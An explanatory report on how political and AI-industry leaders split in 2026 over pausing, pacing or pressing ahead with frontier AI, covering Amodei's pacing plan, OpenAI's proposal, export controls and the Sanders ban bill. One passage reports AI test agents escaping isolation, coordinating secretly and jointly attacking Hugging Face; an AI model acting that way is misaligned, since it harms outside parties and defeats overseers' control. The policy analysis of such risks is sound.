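# How political and corporate leaders divide over pausing or exploiting powerful AI

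## What is being disputed, and by whom?

Political and business leaders disagree about how fast companies should develop the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI), and about what states and firms should do with it. Some want companies to stop building more capable systems. Others, including the heads of several leading AI companies, want development to continue more slowly. A third group, including US President Donald Trump, wants to press on and use the technology to keep the United States ahead of China.

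The AI industry split publicly on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking it to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival OpenAI, and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

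In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had already called for a six-month halt in an open letter that Musk signed. Amodei still thinks the request made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

### The vocabulary

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, describe it as a goal that companies are pursuing and not yet a product. *Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, means AI systems building more capable successors, and it is full when no human takes part. The distinction between partial and full RSI matters because Amodei (2026), in *We Must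 Pace the Frontier*, wrote that RSI is already starting across the industry, while the speed limits he proposed to lawmakers in November aim to prevent full RSI.

A *pause* is a temporary halt to training or developing more capable models, by one company or by many. (Training is the stage in which a model learns from data.) A *ban* is a lasting legal prohibition on building AI above some level of capability. *Pacing* slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Altman has said that progress under pacing would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants a full stop, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's proposal to braking to about 50 km/h, when in his view the driver needs to stop. After Amodei put numbers on his plan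 in November, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called 50 too generous and changed it to 85.

The terms overlap in use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The day he published the essay, he also said that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that the US government should be able to halt development temporarily, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Under the definitions above, the delay is a partial pause because smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A leader's position for or against "a pause" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose work would stop, which part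 of it, for how long, and who could restart it.

Finally, *exploitation* means using powerful AI to gain military, intelligence, economic or political advantage. The term is neutral here. It applies whether a navy uses a model to find security holes in its own networks or to break into someone else's.

### Speed, use and authority

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argued in May 2026 that it was no longer useful to place everyone on a spectrum from "doomers" to "accelerationists", as press coverage often does. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) says that a person can believe that the United States must lead in AI and that ordinary people will gain from its rapid spread, yet still refuse to release the best hacking tools into a country whose hospitals and water systems cannot defend themselves.

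The debate over powerful AI combines separate decisions about how fast capabilities grow and about who gets the strongest models, and for what. Both raise the question of who decides.

The US government's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows that how fast AI is developed and how it is used can be largely separate questions. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, NDTV Profit reported in *US Lifts Export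 Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks later the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

The Trump administration tightly controlled access, but it did not want to slow AI developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the review as a way to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. When the company heads asked for a slower pace in September, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins. He sees the technology as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

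This is consistent, because someone who regards the strongest models as strategic assets has reason both to build them quickly and to keep them out of foreign hands. The June order may have slowed development in one respect, since it locked some of Anthropic's own staff out of its best models. Critics also complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. But these were side effects, and the critics objected to them because they wanted the United States to stay ahead.

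The same episode also raised the question of legal authority. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A month before the order, Frazier had argued that the president lacks the legal power to vet models before release and that Congress would have to grant it. The department instead used export controls, which regulate what leaves the country. That same month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

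Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* records that Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace within days of each other. But they disagree sharply about who should have authority. Amodei wants a federal law. Altman would welcome one, but said in September that the companies need not wait for it. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge a model, and would give competitors a week or two to test each other's. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) describes a fight over speed turning into one over who writes the rules and who can order the industry to stop. That seems a fair reading, and it helps explain why the chief executives' agreement has not produced a common plan.

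### The factions

In this report, an elite faction is a group of people with office, capital or control of a leading company who not only share a position but also act on it together. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. That is joint action of a kind. Musk's contribution that week was a post on X saying that "Dario is right", so the case for including him is weaker.

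Eighteen months earlier, Hausenloy (2025), an independent policy researcher, saw three groups trying to influence the Trump administration. Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, along with Meta and Nvidia, had the most influence, helped by the record $61.5 million that the technology giants spent on federal lobbying in 2024. National security hawks agreed that China must not reach superintelligence first, but disagreed over whether to speed up American development or hold China back. The populist right distrusted the entire project. Hausenloy listed Amodei as an ally of the hawks because he favoured export controls, and identified no bloc of company heads asking for a slower industry.

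The table below lists the main groups as of late 2026. Its entries for people outside the companies are more simplified than the others.

| Faction | Position on speed | Position on use | Leading names | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders for pacing | Keep building, more slowly | Safeguards and outside checks; Amodei would also deny China advanced chips | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk | Control of leading models and of the staff and computers behind them |
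| Advocates of a halt or ban | Stop, at least short of superintelligence | Nobody should have a system that nobody can control | Future of Life Institute, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Scientific standing, petitions, public alarm |
| Advocates of speed | Each company sets its own pace | Wide use, with existing liability law as the check | Donald Trump, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, David Sacks | The presidency, chips, platforms, capital, lobbying |
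| Security officials | Keep the United States ahead | Vetted partners first; licences for foreigners | Howard Lutnick, Jeffrey Kessler, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth | Export licences, defence contracts, security designations |
| Populists in both parties | Wary to hostile | Protect workers and families | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson, Senator Bernie Sanders | Voters, media audiences, seats in Congress |
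| Chinese policy advisers | Develop AI within agreed limits | International red lines on the most dangerous capabilities | Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University | Access to officials who decide |

Some of these groups do not fit the definition well. Hinton and Bengio are eminent computer scientists, but neither holds political office or runs a company. They signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The Chinese advisers have signed statements with Western scientists, including one in Beijing in March 2024 against AI that improves itself without human approval, but China's leaders are free to ignore them.

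Some people also appear in more than one row. Bannon, a former Trump strategist, signed the 2025 statement too. Musk backed a halt in 2023 and pacing in 2026, while running a competing AI company throughout. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar by September 2026 but still advised the president. Like the security officials, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hegseth still formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, a designation the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later put the label on hold, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

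Satya Nadella of Microsoft fits neither the camp that wants to pause AI nor the one that wants to exploit it. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but he also asked for the benefits of AI to spread faster and objected to a handful of firms controlling the process.

### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

In the spring, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, evaluated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that even an unsophisticated attacker could use them to carry out extensive cyberattacks, Frazier reported. Both companies withheld the models from the general public. The White House began to consider a review of models before release, the kind of measure it had firmly opposed until then.

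An incident in July bore on the dispute over how fast AI should be developed. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Some agents ran experiments that hurt their own chances in the test but helped the group, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*.

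The trouble began inside a developer's own test rather than with an outside customer misusing a model, so stricter rules on who may use a finished model would not have been an obvious remedy. It was one of two reasons Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. (A system is "misaligned" when its behaviour departs from what its makers intend.) His fear is informed, but it is a projection, and several of Trump's technology advisers think such fears are overblown.

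Incidents at other companies made it harder to attribute OpenAI's loss of control over its agents to one firm's carelessness. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. Failures at competing companies suggest a weakness in how the field trains and tests its systems, which better management at OpenAI alone would not fix. They also count against Zuckerberg's view that each company can be left to manage its own safety, but they do not refute it, since a company may well fix its own procedures after an incident.

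Amodei's other reason was AI's growing role in AI research. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he added that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If that is so, the time available for checking each new model shrinks as the models improve, and safety teams that keep up now may fall behind. However, the evidence comes largely from the companies themselves, and even where AI writes most of the code, people still choose the research questions and judge the results.

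## What do AI company leaders mean by slowing down?

Amodei responded in September 2026 with a three-step plan for pacing, under which outsiders would confirm that each company had taken long enough to align and safeguard its models. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability.

### The September plan

The plan begins with evaluators embedded in AI companies, who would check whether the companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside the banks they oversee. The other steps depend on this one because rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise to train more slowly if they cannot see the training.

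Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which gives some outside support to Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. Amodei also pointed out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps across the industry.

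It is less clear how much the evaluators can see. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the commitment excellent but wrote that the companies were not granting the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

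Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all the United States with China. Amodei would keep American export controls in place during the talks. The Business Times reported that in November he backed three bills that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supports all three bills.

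He argues, in a reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the controls let democracies negotiate on safety from a position of strength. That may be right, but Beijing would have to accept limits proposed by a government that is also trying to hold back China's AI industry. Amodei warned that some steps might be much harder than others, and said that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

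Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon backed a slower pace, and staff also pressed for one. When Amodei named his goal, he linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress in January, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles, which would apply to companies building models at or near the frontier:

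1. Companies would assess the risks of a model before general release, and also when they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outside testers with government approval, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release or stop its training and use inside the company, following a defined procedure.
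3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation.
5. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet the safety and security standards for that level. If it did not, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

Some of this was already in his June essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for mandatory outside testing and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. The November outline focuses more on what companies do before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack began.

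Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied with the federal law could still have to pay for harm caused by its own negligence.

The testing and the capability standards depend on someone being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to judge reliably what a model might do in future, so approving models one by one is bound to fail. Companies would then, they say, continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). They call this safety-washing or regulatory capture.

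This is a serious objection to any licensing scheme, and Amodei's principles do not fully answer it. His evaluators would examine training as well as the finished model, which should reveal more than testing the finished model alone. He also expects the extra time to improve the science of testing. But if it does not improve quickly enough, officials will have to approve or block models on weak evidence. This problem affects the waiting period less, because the wait applies whether or not anyone has found a danger.

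A company could also follow the letter of the rules but not their purpose. thezvi doubts that any reporting requirement could be written so that a determined company would find it hard to game, and cites Anthropic, which has its own safety policy but wrote a separate framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53. Critics consider the legal framework weaker than the policy. Amodei has argued that the company needs both for flexibility.

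### How the waiting period would work

Amodei proposes a waiting period between the end of one model's training and its use in developing the next. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each better model helps the next arrive sooner. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the delay to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Researchers would study the new model during this period, and the regulator could extend it.

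A fixed wait between AI generations matters more the faster companies can build each one. If building a new generation takes a year, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about a quarter longer. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would make the cycle about four times as long. Even if building took no time, a company could complete only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

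So the rule would cap runaway acceleration, but at a high level. The company could also keep using its older models for research during the wait. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, objected that the waiting periods were too short. He told TechCrunch, in comments quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is right on the arithmetic, but Amodei's aim is narrower. He wants to prevent full RSI, and a waiting period could help with that while still allowing AI to advance much faster than it does now.

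Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. The company is trying it out on models that advance the frontier, and the period starts when training ends. During those two weeks, Anthropic will not use the new model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for security and safety research once it has found the model safe to run internally.

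Amodei called the 14 days a first step and said the company might lengthen them. He argued that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. He has not had to impose the longer wait on Anthropic while its rivals remain free to ignore it. A law would bind them all, which is a fair reason for the two waiting periods to differ, but perhaps not such a large difference.

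Enforcement also differs, because a regulator would oversee the legal waiting period, whereas Anthropic decides for itself what its own covers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that the company decides what counts as capability research, which must wait, and what counts as safety research, which need not. The distinction can be unclear, since making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful.

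### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In November, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

thezvi replied that the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and better verification might overcome it. If he would not, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that it can be made safe, and thezvi found no explanation of that confidence in the essay. Nor did he find one of how Anthropic would recognise that the time had come to stop.

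In June the company itself had seemed more open to the idea. It suggested a global mechanism, modeled on arms control for intermediate-range missiles, to slow or even pause development if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed down. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

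### OpenAI's alternative

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei's waiting period would limit how quickly models improve, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

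The limit would change over time, and could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A company that wanted to pass a threshold would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The test at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

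To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would rely on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) before seeing it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ]

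Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and a lower figure is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it, although competitors could learn from the numbers.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman want to limit how much more intelligent AI is than people, but perplexity only compares how well models predict text.

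They give governments no specific role. They call for shared standards among developers and write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but do not say how it would decide. They also do not say where the first limit would fall, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

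The two plans could still fit together. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability. His waiting period needs such a measure because a regulator would have to decide which models are so much more capable that they must wait. But Amodei would let public authorities stop a company, whereas OpenAI's post relies on agreement among the companies. Both plans also include a promise of last resort. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and Amodei would stop if he concluded that AI could not be built safely. For now, each company would judge for itself whether it had reached that point.

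### What the companies have done

Both companies have accepted some delay since the first essay but have kept releasing their most advanced models, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. The companies say these releases are consistent with pacing. The table lists the main steps. It includes one from before the September essay because Amodei cites it as proof that Anthropic will give up a commercial advantage for safety.

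| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Kept its Mythos-class models from general release and offered them to selected partners for cyberdefence | thezvi, reprinting Amodei |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security | OpenAI |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's first essay | Tech Trenches |
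| 26 October | Anthropic | Filed its prospectus for investors, disclosing that it had delayed a training run by more than a month | Tech Trenches |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Tech Trenches |
| 19 November | Anthropic | Began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange | Tech Trenches |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and introduced the 14-day wait | The Straits Times |

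Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. Delaying this stage affects products that customers would not have seen for months, so the company could slow its next model and still release the current ones on schedule. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January.

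Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. That is true, but the newsletter also gives a reason to believe that a delay took place. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, five weeks before Amodei publicly presented it as a first step towards his principles.

Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 more, Mynavi News reported. It has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and held back some newer models from general release. These measures took money and time, but the figures are the company's own. Anthropic probably sacrificed more by holding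 back the Mythos models. Amodei thinks it gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

After the announcement, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, at $98.85 compared with an offer price of $83. But a stock index was adding the company that day, which required some funds to buy shares, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

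OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This is a good argument for having outside evaluators at every company and publishing their findings.

### The draft bill of October

Anthropic's lobbying fits Amodei's essays less well. On 16 October Politico reported that the company had been quietly showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, be open about the results and submit to independent evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US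 lawmakers*.

The power to stop a model was much more limited. The government could block one only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a very large disaster, with over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that this would leave out other harms, such as fraud. Only the Commerce Department, among federal agencies, could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws, including in California.

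Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework and called them "sensible policies". The draft departs from that framework in at least two respects. The June framework covered four kinds of risk, including automated research that could speed up the other three. The reported grounds for blocking a model omit that risk, even though Amodei's waiting period is meant to control it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also held that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Alex Bores, a New York politician, argued that the draft was too weak to meet that condition and in places weaker than existing state law (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

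Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, was milder at first, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier companies had. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work in an emergency, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

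Bullock also saw a legitimate reason for Anthropic's caution, since a president who disliked a company could abuse emergency powers. Anthropic had some cause to worry, because the government had forced it to withdraw its best models in June. That risk may explain why the draft makes the Commerce Department go to a judge, but not why the danger has to be so large and so close before the judge can act.

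Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety legislation, thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does, because it appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Bullock also objected that the draft did not require auditors to hold a government licence. Without that requirement, he argued, they would compete to offer laboratories the cheapest and least troublesome inspections.

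In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better and took responsibility for it, but he stood by the company's overall record, including its support for SB 53. SB 53 is an awkward example because the October draft would have overridden much of it. His November principles are stricter on the main points in dispute. They call for government-approved testers, leave states free to go further, and would let officials act against unacceptable risks even if catastrophe were not imminent.

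Bullock called the November essay very good but said that Anthropic now had to be judged by its actions. He said the company had backed exactly one federal bill, which attempted none of the sensible things in the essay. He overstated the second point, because the October draft did include testing, disclosure and independent evaluation, as he had recognised at the time. He had better grounds for saying that Anthropic had promoted a federal safety bill much weaker than the one its chief executive now describes.

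Amodei has promised that getting as much of his outline passed as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, though he says he would love to be wrong. He proposes to write the bill that the essay describes and then ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

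## Who wants development stopped, and why?

Senator Bernie Sanders thinks slowing AI development is not enough. He said in September 2026 that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes and not "just ease up on the gas pedal". Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. They also want to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

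Some employees of AI companies support those who want development stopped. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

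### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. The Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were still in committee when Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The permanent ban would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. It would also apply to systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, according to a press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also lists acquiring and distributing either kind of system as offences,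 and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds owning and funding.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had first set a lower threshold. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have tried to apply that to chatbots already on sale. The later wording avoids this problem but is still hard to enforce, because a court would have to decide which domains count and how to compare a machine with a person in each. Arms control treaties, by contrast, usually ban things that inspectors can measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, covered ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km.

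The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is more concrete. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The list could restrict companies long before anyone builds a superintelligence, since OpenAI's agents already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with these traits, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for.

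The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the threshold is well below the level of the most advanced systems of 2026. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune systems above the threshold, or deploy those they had not yet released. The ban on modification would also prevent a company from retraining a released model to repair a safety flaw, unless the law made an exception.

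The pause would begin at once and last, with no fixed end date, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. The president would appoint the department's head, so a hostile president could defeat the sponsors' purpose by leaving posts empty, which would prolong the pause, or by quickly filling them with people who would approve lax rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. Tom's Guide reported that officials could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

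Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its assets and receive what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning it must dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

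In March, Sanders had tried a different approach with his draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors can see a building site more easily than they can judge a model's intelligence, but companies could still train new models in existing data centres. The moratorium also attracts people who care more about electricity bills or land than about superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon have allied against data centres.

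### The 2025 statement

Bannon and Sanders's allies also overlap in opposing superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing it at least until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed, but no chief executive of a leading AI company did. Other signatories include Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

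The statement's signatories can agree on a prohibition for different reasons. The statement mentions extinction, but also people losing their economic role, freedom and dignity. A bishop or a trade unionist could accept it while thinking extinction far-fetched. Because it covers such a range of concerns, the statement is good evidence that opposition crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that its signatories would support any particular law.

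The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which about 64% thought that developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or never build it. An organisation that campaigns for a prohibition commissioned the poll, and most respondents had probably not thought much about the subject, but the result suggests that the condition of public support would be hard to meet.

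The scientific condition could also be hard to meet under a prohibition, because researchers may need to study more capable systems before they can agree on how to control them. Advocates of a prohibition reply that scientists understand little about even existing models and could make progress for years without building stronger ones. Amodei has partly accepted this, since he complained that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from but does not say the same about today's.

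### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the risk of uncontrollable AI for about two decades, wants governments to stop AI development together. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

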